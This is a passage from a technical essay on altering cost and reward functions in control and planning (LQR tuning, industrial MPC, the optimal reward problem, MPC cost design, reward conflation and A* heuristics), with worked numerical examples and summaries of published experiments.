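The same case shows why the condition on infinite horizons matters. Under the best rule, the real state halves at every step, but the model predicts that it will grow by half. The standard infinite-horizon solution for the corrected cost is $a = -\tfrac{4}{3}s$. On the real system, that rule has a cost of about $5.1s^2$, more than two and a half times the optimum.

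The stage cost may have to change even when the model is perfect. *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* (Kordabad, Zanon and Gros, 2022) extended the theorem to planners that don't discount the future. Engineers like these planners because their stability is easier to prove. If the task does discount the future, the coded cost has to include an extra term, $(\gamma - 1)\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$, at each step to compensate.

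### Weights as knobs in control engineering

Control engineers were adjusting cost weights to get good behaviour decades before this proof. Their standard tool is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. It assumes a linear model, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, and a quadratic cost, $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight the state and the control effort. A formula gives the feedback rule, $u = Fx$, that minimises this cost. The gain $F$ depends on both the model and the weights, so an engineer who dislikes the result can change either.

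Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, looked for every cost that makes a given control rule optimal, thereby treating a cost as a label for a controller. Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, cite Kalman's results to justify tuning the weights $Q$ and $R$ instead of $F$ itself. Every stabilising rule with a certain margin of robustness is optimal for some choice of weights. An engineer who searches over weights therefore misses only rules that would destabilise the model or tolerate little error in it. This is a good reason to tune the weights, even if they don't express what anyone wants.

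Engineers went further with a method called loop transfer recovery. When sensors can't measure the whole state, designers combine the LQR with a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements. The combination, known as LQG, is optimal if the model is right but can be fragile if the model is slightly wrong. *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* describes recovery as a "heuristic remedy" for this fragility. In one version, explained in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the engineer first designs a filter whose own feedback loop performs well and tolerates model error, then picks LQR parameters that make the complete controller imitate that loop. The usual way to do this is to let the weight on control effort shrink towards zero. Designers choose that weight for its effect on the loop rather than to reflect how much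 control effort matters.

According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), Huibert Kwakernaak first showed how to meet performance specifications in this way, and John Doyle and Gunter Stein later did the same for robustness. A Honeywell report for the US Office of Naval Research describes a method for choosing LQG design parameters to meet robustness and sensitivity specifications. In *The LQG/LTR procedure for multivariable feedback control design*, Stein and Athans (1987) developed a formal procedure for augmenting the weights so that engineers can specify a system's sensitivity almost arbitrarily. The procedure applies to "minimum-phase" systems, which, roughly, do not start by moving the wrong way.

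In all this work, designers start with a specification and choose weights that satisfy it. Bernhardsson and Åström's course slides, *Control System Design*, list the topic as "Design tricks, how to tune the knobs". Ravanbod-Hosseini, Noll and Apkarian report in *On a generalization of the LTR procedure* that practitioners often use recovery when an LQG design is too sensitive, but that gaining robustness this way often causes a considerable loss of performance.

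### Move suppression in industrial MPC

A weight on effort can keep a system stable even when the true objective doesn't penalize effort. Suppose that in the scalar example the true $r$ is 0 and the true $b$ is 3, while the model still has $b = 1$. With a coded weight of 0, the planner always pushes by $-x$, so the state goes from 1 to −2, then to 4, then to −8, growing without limit. Any coded weight above 0.5 stops the growth, and a weight of 2 brings the system to its target in one step.

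MPC products for refineries and chemical plants contain a weight that can make up for a wrong model. Qin and Badgwell (2003) surveyed the commercial products and found that they all minimise approximately the same kind of function. It adds up penalties for departures of the outputs from their desired path, broken output limits, departures of the inputs from their targets, and changes in the inputs from one moment to the next. Engineers call the last penalty *move suppression*.

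Plant operators want to avoid excessive valve movements, so part of this weight is a real preference. But it also deals with a difficulty in the calculation. Two outputs, such as the temperatures of neighbouring trays in a distillation column, may respond almost identically to every input. To control them independently, the planner would have to make very large moves in response to very small errors. In the product DMC-plus, engineers can raise the move suppression factors until the erratic movement stops. Nobody can tell from the resulting number how much of it reflects the operators' preference.

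A rival product, RMPCT, handles the same difficulty by changing the model. It splits the process model into directions of response, discards those in which the process hardly moves, and plans with what remains. Qin and Badgwell comment that if the discarded effects are small compared with the model's uncertainty, it may be better to ignore them anyway. So two competing products make the same correction, one in the cost function and the other in the model.

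Engineers also set these weights with model error in mind. They typically simulate the finished controller, vary the strength and speed of the modelled responses to see whether the tuning still works, and refine it once the controller is running the plant. Qin and Badgwell add that turning control requirements into a consistent set of weights became increasingly hard on large problems. Some vendors responded by letting engineers rank limits and outputs by priority, so that the controller drops the least important first. Rankings are easier to read than weights, which is some evidence that designers can restore part of the separation by choosing a suitable form for the objective.

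### Tuning weights on real hardware

Two experiments on balancing machines measured how much tuned weights can differ from what the designers want. The comparison is unusually clear because the researchers wrote down both costs. In *A Self-Tuning LQR Approach Demonstrated on an Inverted Pendulum*, Trimpe, Millane and colleagues (2014) call the two sets of numbers *performance weights* and *design weights*. The performance weights are fixed and define the score for how well the machine balances, so they represent the task objective. The design weights are the coded cost. A tuning program varies them, computes a new controller from the same imperfect model, tries it out and scores the result with the performance weights. Trimpe and colleagues say that designers often do this by hand.

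The first test used a simulated pendulum and a model that underestimated its mass and length by 20%. The performance weights were 100 on the angle and 100 on the angular speed. When the design weights were set to the same numbers, the controller's cost was 30% above the optimum. The best design weights were 2,061 and 284.5, which gave the wrong model the same gain, to the precision reported, as the true model had with the performance weights. In 1,000 runs of 80 simulated trials each, the tuning program always improved the controller, and in half the runs it came within 5% of the optimal cost.

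Tuning the weights over 24 balancing trials on a real pendulum reduced the cost by 19%. Noisy sensors and the approximate model had both made the original controller suboptimal, so the new weights probably made up for both. The method may not work everywhere, since Trimpe and colleagues mention an earlier team that found LQR weights ineffective as tuning parameters in its application.

In the 2016 experiment, Marco and colleagues had a robot arm balance a pole by moving its hand. They used Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates how the cost depends on the weights and uses that estimate to choose which weights to try next. With a short pole and their best model, 20 trials reduced the cost by 31.9%. They then switched to a pole twice as long but deliberately kept the short pole's model. With the performance weights in the planner, the system became unstable. After 20 more trials,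 the arm balanced the long pole well.

| Weight on | Performance cost, both poles | Tuned for short pole | Tuned for long pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the pole | 100 | 0.5 | 162.5 |
| Speed of the hand | 200 | 140 | 0.5 |

The same people wanted the same thing for both poles, but the tuned weights alone would suggest that one designer cared almost entirely about the speed of the hand and another about the speed of the pole. The exact values deserve some caution, since 0.5 was the lowest the search allowed and there was only one such search for each pole. But a further search over four weights for the long pole, which cut the cost by about another third, again gave the hand's speed almost no weight, 0.25 compared with 200 in the performance cost.

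These results support the tuning view for the planner itself, but they also show that a separate objective can exist in the program that tunes the planner. The performance weights in that program can still be read and taken literally. The designers could replace those weights, but would then have to repeat the balancing trials.

### Learning the cost automatically

More recent work applies the same idea to MPC, often citing Gros and Zanon's theorem as the reason. Cai, Kordabad and colleagues (2021), in *MPC-based Reinforcement Learning for a Simplified Freight Mission of Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, simulated a ship that follows a path around obstacles and then docks. The ship planned with a different cost from the one used to judge it, which they argued was rational for three reasons: the model was imperfect, each plan covered only 60 of the mission's roughly 550 steps, and the judging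 cost switched abruptly from path-following to docking near the quay, which would have made planning much harder. The planner's cost therefore blended path-following and docking. Reinforcement learning adjusted several weights in this blend, along with a disturbance term in the model and a safety margin around obstacles.

In this case, the planner's cost weights make up for errors in the model, the short horizon and the solver's limitations, so an engineer who corrected only the model could not tell how much of each weight to remove.

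Gros and Zanon's simulations provide a check on this explanation. In one, an economic MPC controlled an evaporator whose feed and temperatures varied at random, while the model assumed that they were constant. Learning reduced the cost by about 7%, mainly by keeping the product more concentrated so that it broke the quality limit less often. When they made the simulated plant match the model exactly, learning left the parameters essentially unchanged, as we would expect if the earlier changes made up for model error. In another simulation, the program could adjust the cost and the limits but not the model. Performance improved, but less than when it could adjust the model too. The theorem guarantees that adjusting the cost alone is enough only if the cost can take any form, and this one had few adjustable parts.

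Reiter and colleagues describe a large and growing set of methods that combine MPC with reinforcement learning. Esfahani and Velni (2025), in *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, add Bayesian optimisation because reinforcement learning alone needs many trials and can settle on mediocre settings. Their program, which they tested in simulation, uses noisy measurements of the real cost and estimates of its slope to search for better MPC parameters. They also cite a project that used Bayesian optimisation to choose MPC cost weights for a water reservoir system.

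They present learning the cost as an alternative to learning a better model, and warn that a model can fit the data well and still give unsatisfactory control. However, their version of the theorem corrects the cost of every step except the first. The summed cost therefore reduces to the true cost of the first action plus $\gamma V^*$ of the state that the model predicts next. This gives the right answer only if the error in that first prediction doesn't affect the choice of action. In the scalar example, it would leave the planner at −0.5. Gros and Zanon's version also corrects the first step, so it doesn't have this problem.

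### The reply that the error belongs in the model

Defenders of separateness can answer that engineers should repair the model and leave the cost alone. This is easy in the scalar example. After the first push of −0.5 the state is 0, but the model predicted 0.5. The push had twice the expected effect, so the planner can calculate that $b = 2$. The designers can then enter whatever $r$ they want. Trimpe and colleagues recognise this as one of the two ways to improve an LQR, but chose to adjust the weights instead, partly to avoid having to identify the model.

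This repair removes the need to alter the cost when the model has the right form and only its parameter values are wrong, provided the correct values can be determined from the data. Often the form is wrong as well. Kordabad and colleagues point out that engineers usually prefer simple models in MPC for computational reasons, and such models may be unable to represent the real dynamics. Gros and Zanon warn that fitting such a model to data can make the control worse. The model that fits best overall may fit poorly in the situations where decisions depend on it.

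*Disturbance estimation* is a more modest fix that most of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey used. At each step the controller subtracts its prediction from the measured output and adds the difference to its later predictions. For stable processes, this removes the lasting offset that a constant disturbance or a model error would otherwise cause. If a steady crosswind pushes a vehicle off its path, its designers don't need to raise the penalty for leaving the path.

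The method assumes that the error stays the same when the action changes. It fails in the scalar example because the error there is proportional to the push. Suppose the planner, with the true weight of 1, adds its last prediction error to its next prediction. It pushes by −0.5 and happens to land exactly on the target. It then pushes by 0.25 to counter a disturbance that isn't there, and ends up swinging forever between points about a third of a unit either side of the target. Qin and Badgwell report that industrial products need special fixes for processes that, like this one, accumulate the effects of past inputs.

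A different approach is to admit that the model is uncertain. *Robust MPC* plans for several possible models at once, minimising either the average cost or the worst. Suppose the engineers believe that $b$ has mean $\bar b$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average cost of a push is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x+bu)^2\big] + r u^2 = (x+\bar b u)^2 + (r+\sigma^2)\,u^2$$

Uncertainty about $b$ therefore has the same effect as extra weight on effort. If $b$ is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the variance is 1, and a planner with the true weight of 1 behaves as if it were certain that $b = 2$ and had a weight of 2. This is probably the best argument for the reply, because it shows that a cautious weight may be making up for uncertainty about $b$. The engineers can include that uncertainty in the model instead and leave $r$ at 1. If the designers later want $r = 4$, they can set it to 4, and the planner will still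 add the right amount of caution.

This removes the need to alter the cost when the engineers can say honestly how wrong the model might be. The caution raises the cost of the push from 0.20 to 0.22 if $b$ turns out to be 2 after all. In Qin and Badgwell's survey, RMPCT was the only product that tuned itself for robustness automatically. Users entered estimates of the model's uncertainty, and the software computed tuning parameters for the worst case. It still changed the tuning, but for a stated reason that others could check against data. However, the estimates can also be tuned. Gros and Zanon suggest letting the learning program adjust the probabilities of the different models, and after that adjustment the probabilities may no longer describe anyone's beliefs.

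Engineers can also choose a model for the quality of the decisions it leads to instead of the accuracy of its predictions. In the scalar example, they would keep $r = 1$ and look for a value of $b$ that makes the planner choose −0.4. Both $b = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ work, because each satisfies $b/(b^2+1) = 0.4$. The model with $b = 0.5$ makes even less accurate predictions than the original model, but its decisions are perfect for this cost. Something similar happened in one of Gros and Zanon's simulations, where learning adjusted both the model and the cost. Performance improved, but the model's parameters did not approach those of the real system.

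Choosing the model this way removes the need to alter the current cost, but may make it harder to switch to a new one. With $b = 0.5$ in the model and a new weight of 4, the planner chooses about −0.12, at a real cost of 0.64. The original wrong model gave a lower real cost, 0.52. The engineers could reduce this risk by selecting the model on more than one cost. Only $b = 2$ gives the best decision for both $r = 1$ and $r = 4$.

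## Cost functions altered to make up for limited search

Even a planner with a perfect model can need altered weights if its search is limited. Suppose the delivery robot comes up behind a slow cleaning cart. To pass it, the robot has to cross rough ground, which the university considers as bad as 6 seconds of delay. Each second behind the cart delays the robot by half a second. The robot plans ten seconds ahead, and its terminal cost is based on driving at top speed after that. It therefore compares a 6-second penalty for passing with a 5-second delay for staying, and stays. It repeats this comparison every second with the same result, so if the cart goes the same way for two minutes, the robot loses a minute.

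If the engineers raise the weight on delay from 1 to 1.5, staying costs 7.5 and the robot passes. But the robot will now also pass a cart that is going to turn off after nine seconds, which costs 6 to save 4.5. If the same weights guide its choice of route, the robot will take the courtyard (1.5 × 100 + 6 × 12 = 222) instead of the service road that the university prefers (1.5 × 160 = 240), even with a correct model.

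### The optimal reward problem

In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward an agent should have if its behaviour is to do best by some separate standard. They were thinking of evolution, which selects animals for leaving descendants but gives them appetites for other things, such as food. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, put the same question to engineers:

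$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, U_O(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle \,\big]$$

Here $G(R)$ is the agent, with all its limitations, given the reward function $R$. Running it in the environment $M$ produces a history $h$ of observations and actions. The designer scores that history with $U_O(h)$, the sum or average of the designer's own reward, $R_O$. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to consider. $R_O$ expresses the task objective, while $R$ is the coded cost with its sign reversed.

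The formula evaluates $R$ only by the behaviour it leads to. If $\mathcal{R}$ includes $R_O$, the best choice cannot do worse than $R_O$, so the remaining questions are how often it does better and by how much.

A simulation in Sorg's thesis shows how far the best reward for an agent can differ from the designer's objective. On a 6-by-6 grid, an agent can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry a worm to another square and use it to catch a fish, worth 1. This agent learns by trial and error instead of planning, and needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of different lengths. With between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best reward for these lifetimes made worms very attractive and penalised fish heavily, the reverse of the designer's preference. For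 lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms.

Sorg compares such rewards to the fear of snakes, drawing on an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Many people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that evolution produced a general fear because people are not good at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can be fatal.

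### Short plans and hidden worms

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) measured how the benefit of an altered reward depends on how far ahead an agent plans. Their agent was a bird on a 3-by-3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor. When the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten.

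From the worst position, the bird has to look eight steps ahead to find a plan that includes eating. With a shorter search, every plan has a predicted reward of zero and the bird moves at random. The altered reward therefore included a second term, $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. This term is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago, so it encourages the bird to search the corridors systematically.

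Sorg and his co-authors searched for the best weights on the two terms at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so the reward made no difference. At depth 8 or more, the designer's own reward was already optimal. At depths in between, the altered reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. The bird has five possible actions, so two more steps mean 25 times as many action sequences to consider.

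In a second experiment, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could see the worm only when standing on it. It also treated its current observation as the full state, so its plans ignored where it had already looked.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Planner with the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Planner with the altered reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
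| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 9 |

With the designer's reward, the planner did about 700 times worse than random movement. According to Sorg's thesis, it tended to get stuck exploring the same place repeatedly. The unbounded agent, by contrast, solved the problem as a POMDP and kept track of the corridors it had checked. The best altered reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something new, so someone reading these weights would think the designer cared mostly about novelty.

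Two further experiments offer some support for separateness. In one, the bird's sensors could not distinguish two squares in a dark room. In the other, a fan blew the bird back in a way that its model could not represent. The altered reward now included a penalty for entering places where the model's recent predictions had been wrong. The weights that worked best in the dark room also worked well with the fan. The bird earned 0.0782 worms per step with them, compared with 0.0806 with weights chosen for the fan and 0.0335 with the designer's reward.

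The penalty therefore seems to have corrected a weakness the agent has in more than one environment. Engineers could label such a term as a correction and store it separately from the reward for worms. Because the term depends on measured prediction errors, it would also shrink almost to nothing if someone repaired the model, whereas a weight of 18 on crowding people would not.

### What a terminal cost can correct

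The usual remedy for short plans is a terminal cost. Programmers of game-playing systems call the equivalent a leaf-evaluation heuristic, because it assigns a value to the last position on each branch of the search. If a good terminal cost fully solved the problem, designers could leave the stage cost alone.

Sorg's thesis shows that the optimal value function $V^*$ is a perfect terminal value if a planner's only limitation is its short horizon and it correctly averages over everything that could happen within that horizon. No altered reward can do better in that case. But planners for large problems estimate those averages from samples, which introduces errors throughout the plan.

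Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the planner's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be +1 or −1. The higher of the two estimates is +1 three times out of four, so on average the planner values the choice at 0.5. A planner that looks several steps ahead repeats this mistake at every step. UCT, a widely used method that samples whole sequences of actions, can underestimate the value of a good position because its averages include early samples of many poor actions.

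A terminal value can't correct all these errors because it depends only on where a plan ends. Sorg proves that it has the same effect as potential-based shaping. If two plans start and end in the same states and earn equal reward under the designer's objective, adding a terminal value still gives them equal scores. An altered stage reward can score one higher, for example the plan that passes through states where the planner's estimates are more reliable.

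In random 5-by-5 mazes with eight pits, Sorg gave a sampling planner the exact optimal value function, $V^*$, as its terminal value. The planner did better looking one step ahead than three, because longer plans accumulated more sampling error. With altered stage rewards, it behaved nearly optimally at every depth tested.

In the board game Othello, the planner sampled 100 sequences per move, and the altered rewards and terminal values used the same simple description of the board. Altered rewards were no better than terminal values when the planner looked 2 moves ahead, but were clearly better at 16 moves. At 32 moves, the best altered reward and the best terminal value were statistically indistinguishable. Sorg suggests that 100 samples were too few for such long sequences, so the errors became too large for either method to correct.

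### Costs that contain the answer

An altered reward can encode the solution to the problem. Suppose a designer already knows the right action in every state, and gives a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other. Any exact planner that looks at least one step ahead will then choose the right actions, however bad its model is.

The theorem in Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, is more general. Take any table of scores $C(s,a)$ for actions, and any model $T$, and set

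$$R(s,a) = C(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} C(s',a')$$

A planner that uses this reward and looks ahead without limit will calculate exactly the scores in $C$, because the reward subtracts whatever the model adds, much as in the theorem by Gros and Zanon. A reward function can therefore specify a goal that the planner must work out how to reach, or the actions themselves, so that nothing is left to work out. Most altered costs lie somewhere between these two cases, and we can't tell where from their form alone.

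### A simulated car that plans five steps ahead

The clearest evidence about MPC comes from Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*. They used a driving simulator in which the true cost $C_w$ is a weighted sum of terms for collisions, leaving the road, lane position and departures from a target speed. The weights $w$ express the task objective. The researchers looked for the coded weights that make the car drive best by the true cost:

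$$w' = \arg\min_{v} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_w\big(x_t,\, u_t(v)\big)\Big]$$

Here $u_t(v)$ is the action the planner takes at step $t$ with coded weights $v$, and $x_t$ is the state the car actually reaches. This is the optimal reward problem for MPC. The planner planned 5 steps ahead, while the task lasted 15 or 20 steps. An evolutionary search program generated 85 sets of weights, drove the car with each and kept the best.

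In the first scenario, the car is behind a slower one and could change lanes. Crossing the lane line has an immediate cost, and five steps are too few for the higher speed to offset it, so with the true weights the car slows down and stays in its lane. The best coded cost penalises the car for being in the centre of its lane, although the true cost contains no preference between lanes. With this coded cost, the car changes lanes, which reduces the true cost of the drive by 86%.

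Jain and colleagues also tried a learned terminal cost in this scenario. It achieved a 60% reduction with the true stage cost and an 80% reduction with the altered cost. The altered cost alone had achieved 86%. They conclude that the two methods complement each other, but if the percentages share a baseline, as they appear to, adding the terminal cost did not improve on the altered cost alone, possibly because both corrected for the same short horizon.

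In the second scenario, the car has to move into the right lane, but another car is in the way. The best plan is to slow down, let the other car pass and then merge. The planner improves an initial plan in small steps, and with the true cost it ends up with a plan that stays in the left lane. The best coded cost raised the penalty for being far from the right lane and lowered the penalty for a collision. The high collision penalty had probably kept the planner from reaching the better plan from its initial one. With the altered cost, the car slowed and merged, and the true cost, which still included the full collision penalty, fell by 24%.

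Lowering the collision penalty made the car drive better by the designers' original standard, but an auditor who read only the coded weights would conclude that the designers had become more willing to risk a crash. The auditor would still have good reason to worry. The lower penalty was safe with a search that found this particular plan, but a better search might find plans that save time by risking a collision, which the experiment did not test.

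The third scenario involves information the car does not have yet. A slow car ahead is straddling the lane line, and its driver is equally likely to choose either lane. The best response is to keep going and take whichever lane turns out to be free. MPC does not find this response because it evaluates a fixed sequence of actions, without accounting for later replanning.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down now costs 4, one more step on the lane line costs 2, and ending up behind the other car costs 10. Keeping going really costs 2, since the car will see which lane is free. But the planner has to pick a lane in advance and assumes a 50% chance of being wrong, so it calculates a cost of 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 and slows down. If the engineers double the penalty for slowing and halve the one for the lane line, the planner compares 8 with 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and keeps going. Jain and colleagues'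 search changed the two weights in the same directions and reduced the true cost by 49%.

In all three scenarios the planner's model was exact, so the new weights can't have been making up for model error. The researchers then added a wind that the model did not include and searched for weights again. The search found weights that performed about as well in the wind as the earlier ones had without it. The researchers did not test the earlier weights in the wind, so this experiment tested only retuning.

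The percentages come from one starting position in each scenario, the same one the search program used to choose the weights. Jain and colleagues therefore tested other weights on 24 new starts. In the first two scenarios, weights tuned on just one start did better than the true cost on the new starts. In the third, weights tuned on fewer than five starts often did worse than the true cost, while those tuned on more than five did consistently better.

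In *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning*, Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a much larger system, a simulated human body with 700 muscles. Their planner tries 64 possible movements over the next 0.3 seconds. To teach the body to kick a football, they defined the true cost as the squared distance of each body part from its position in a reference movement. They then used Bayesian optimisation to set each body part's weight in the planner's cost. The optimisation tried 100 sets of weights in about five hours and produced a kick much closer to the reference than the initial weights did.

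The planner used the simulator as its model, so its predictions were exact here too. Its remaining limitations were the short horizon, the small number of samples and the planning delay. Wei and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid designing rewards by hand. People still had to define the true cost, but it was easy to write down.

### Good places to be

Engineers who alter a cost by hand often add a bonus for states that tend to lead to success. The delivery robot's designers might give it a bonus for being at the foot of the library ramp, since parcels reach the library that way. Being there is not itself something the university wants. The bonus represents a *value*, meaning how well things are likely to go from there, which depends on where the ramp leads and what the robot does next. If the library moved its parcel desk to another entrance, the value would change even though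 the university still wanted the same things.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function mixes the two. They say that a reward $\hat r$ *conflates* the true reward $r$ with the value $V^*$ to degree $\beta$ if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V^*$$

for some constants $c > 0$ and $k$, with $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The constants are there because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount at every step, doesn't change which policy has the highest average.

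Their main example has three states. The agent usually waits in a common state, with reward 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching a stepping stone, with reward −1. From there it can stay, or move to the goal, which has a large reward $M$, and then return to the common state. The best policy is always to move on. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the agent stays on the stepping stone forever if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible.

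With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Relative to the common state, the stepping stone has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99. If the designer's reward contains 3% value, the stepping stone's reward rises from −1 to about 1.9. Under the altered reward, an agent that stays there collects about 1.9 per step, while one that keeps cycling collects about 1.

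The same altered reward would help a planner that looks only one step ahead. Such a planner never leaves the common state under the true reward, because leaving brings only a penalty within one step. With the altered reward, it moves to the stepping stone for 1.9, and then to the goal for almost 100. A planner that looks two steps ahead, however, can plan to collect 1.9 first and go to the goal afterwards. It makes the same plan at every step, so it never reaches the goal.

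| Reward in the planner | True average, looking one step ahead | True average, looking two or more steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.97 |
| True reward with 3% value mixed in | 0.97 | −1 |

In this example, each reward is the best choice for one planner and a bad choice for the other. An engineer who upgraded the planner without changing the reward would go from the best possible result to the worst.

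Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it gives no net credit for staying in a good place, but many rewards lack this protection. When people train a reward function by choosing between short clips of behaviour, they may prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen after it ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps this way, and the learning program assumes they judge only immediate reward, the program learns $V^*$ up to a constant.

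Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent must climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly, and that their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. They expect problems where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and valuable but unrewarding states are easy to stay in.

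### Whether more computing would remove the need

Defenders of separateness can reply that altered costs are needed only until faster computers let planners use the true cost. The first bird experiment supports them, since the designer's own reward was optimal once the bird could plan eight steps ahead. In 2010 Sorg and his co-authors conjectured that altered rewards do not help an unbounded agent, and that their benefit shrinks as designers can choose from a wider range of agents. The 2011 thesis treats the first part as settled, since an unbounded agent with the designer's reward is already optimal by the designer's standard.

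"Unbounded" here means having a suitable model and form of plan as well as a fast computer. The bird that could not see the worm planned without limit and still did worse than chance, because it needed a memory of where it had looked and a model that used that memory. Faster hardware might make such a model practical to run, but engineers would still have to build it. The car behind an undecided driver needs plans that branch according to what it will observe, and longer plans without branches would not help. The number of branches multiplies with every observation.

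Extra computing can even make a planner perform worse if engineers use it to look further ahead. In Sorg's mazes, the planner with the exact $V^*$ did better with a shorter horizon. Using the computing for more samples instead would reduce the noise. The bird experiments also suggest that an altered reward helps most at intermediate search depths, so upgrading a very weak planner could at first increase the benefit of altering its reward.

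The reply is right about where enough improvement would lead, but until then engineers may have to search for new weights after every upgrade. In the thesis, Sorg does not count the computing used in that search, and calls for a comparison with using the same amount on the agent itself. Wei and colleagues' search took five hours, which suggests that the computing needed can be modest in a simulator. On a real vehicle, engineers would have to test-drive every set of weights, including those that make the vehicle drive badly.

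## Knowledge of the objective inside search heuristics

Engineers can also improve a limited search by giving it a better heuristic, without changing the coded cost function. But a heuristic that estimates the remaining cost has to make assumptions about that function. If someone later changes the cost function but not the heuristic, the search will still be guided by the old costs. How much harm this does depends on where the heuristic came from and whether the search runs to the end.

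### A* and its heuristic

The standard example is A* (pronounced "A-star"), a search method that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For each place $n$ that it has reached, A* computes

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from $n$ to the goal. At each step the program takes the waiting place with the lowest $f$ and adds its neighbours to the waiting list. It stops when the place it takes is the goal.

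A* always returns the lowest-cost route if its heuristic is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Estimates that are too low slow the search but don't change this result. Suppose A* is about to accept a route that costs 5 when one that costs 3 exists. Some place on the better route must still be waiting to be explored. Its $g$ is the cost of the first part of that route, and its $h$ is at most the cost of the rest, so its $f$ is at most 3. A* would have explored it before accepting a route with an $f$ of 5. If the heuristic overestimated the remaining cost, that place's $f$ could be above 5, and A* could miss the better route.

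Consider a map with a start S, a goal G and two places between them, A and B. The road costs are 1 for S–A, 4 for A–G, 2 for S–B and 5 for B–G. The heuristic is exact, so it gives 4 at A and 5 at B. A* compares 1 + 4 = 5 for A with 2 + 5 = 7 for B, goes to A, reaches the goal at a cost of 5 and stops.

Now the objective changes so that B–G costs 1, and the route through B costs 3 in total. If nobody updates the heuristic, A* still computes 7 for B. It reaches the goal through A at a cost of 5 and stops without expanding B.

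| Costs | Heuristic | $f$ at A | $f$ at B | Route returned | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 5 | 7 | Through A, 5 | 5 |
| B–G falls to 1 | Original | 5 | 7 | Through A, 5 | 3 |
| B–G falls to 1 | Updated | 5 | 3 | Through B, 3 | 3 |
| A–G rises to 9 | Original | 5 | 7 | Through B, 7 | 7 |

In the last row a cost has risen instead. A* tries A first but finds that the goal now costs 10 through A. B is still on the open list with an $f$ of 7, so A* tries it next and returns the right route. The old heuristic works whenever costs only rise. It never exceeded the old remaining cost, and the new remaining cost is at least as high, so the heuristic is still admissible. The search may take longer, because the heuristic now underestimates more.

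The heuristic is also easy to repair when costs fall. In the example, no road costs less than a fifth of what it did, so dividing the old heuristic by five restores the guarantee. A* then computes 1.8 for A and 3 for B, makes one unnecessary visit to A and returns the route through B. Without the division, A* can return a route that costs up to five times the optimum.

Potential-based shaping, described earlier, explains the error. A* behaves like a search without a heuristic in which each road from $x$ to $y$ costs an extra $h(y) - h(x)$. With the old heuristic and the new costs, the adjusted totals are 0 for the route through A and −2 for the route through B, so the complete routes are still ranked correctly. But the adjusted cost of B–G is 1 + 0 − 5 = −4, and the search can safely stop at the goal only if no unexplored road has a negative adjusted cost. The old heuristic therefore doesn't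 change the objective, but it makes the search stop too early. A terminal cost, or a leaf-evaluation heuristic in a game program, is different because it remains part of the score of a plan that ends before the goal.

### Heuristics computed afresh for each problem

Some planners compute their heuristics from each new problem, some look them up in tables prepared in advance, and some use handwritten rules. A new objective affects each kind of planner differently.

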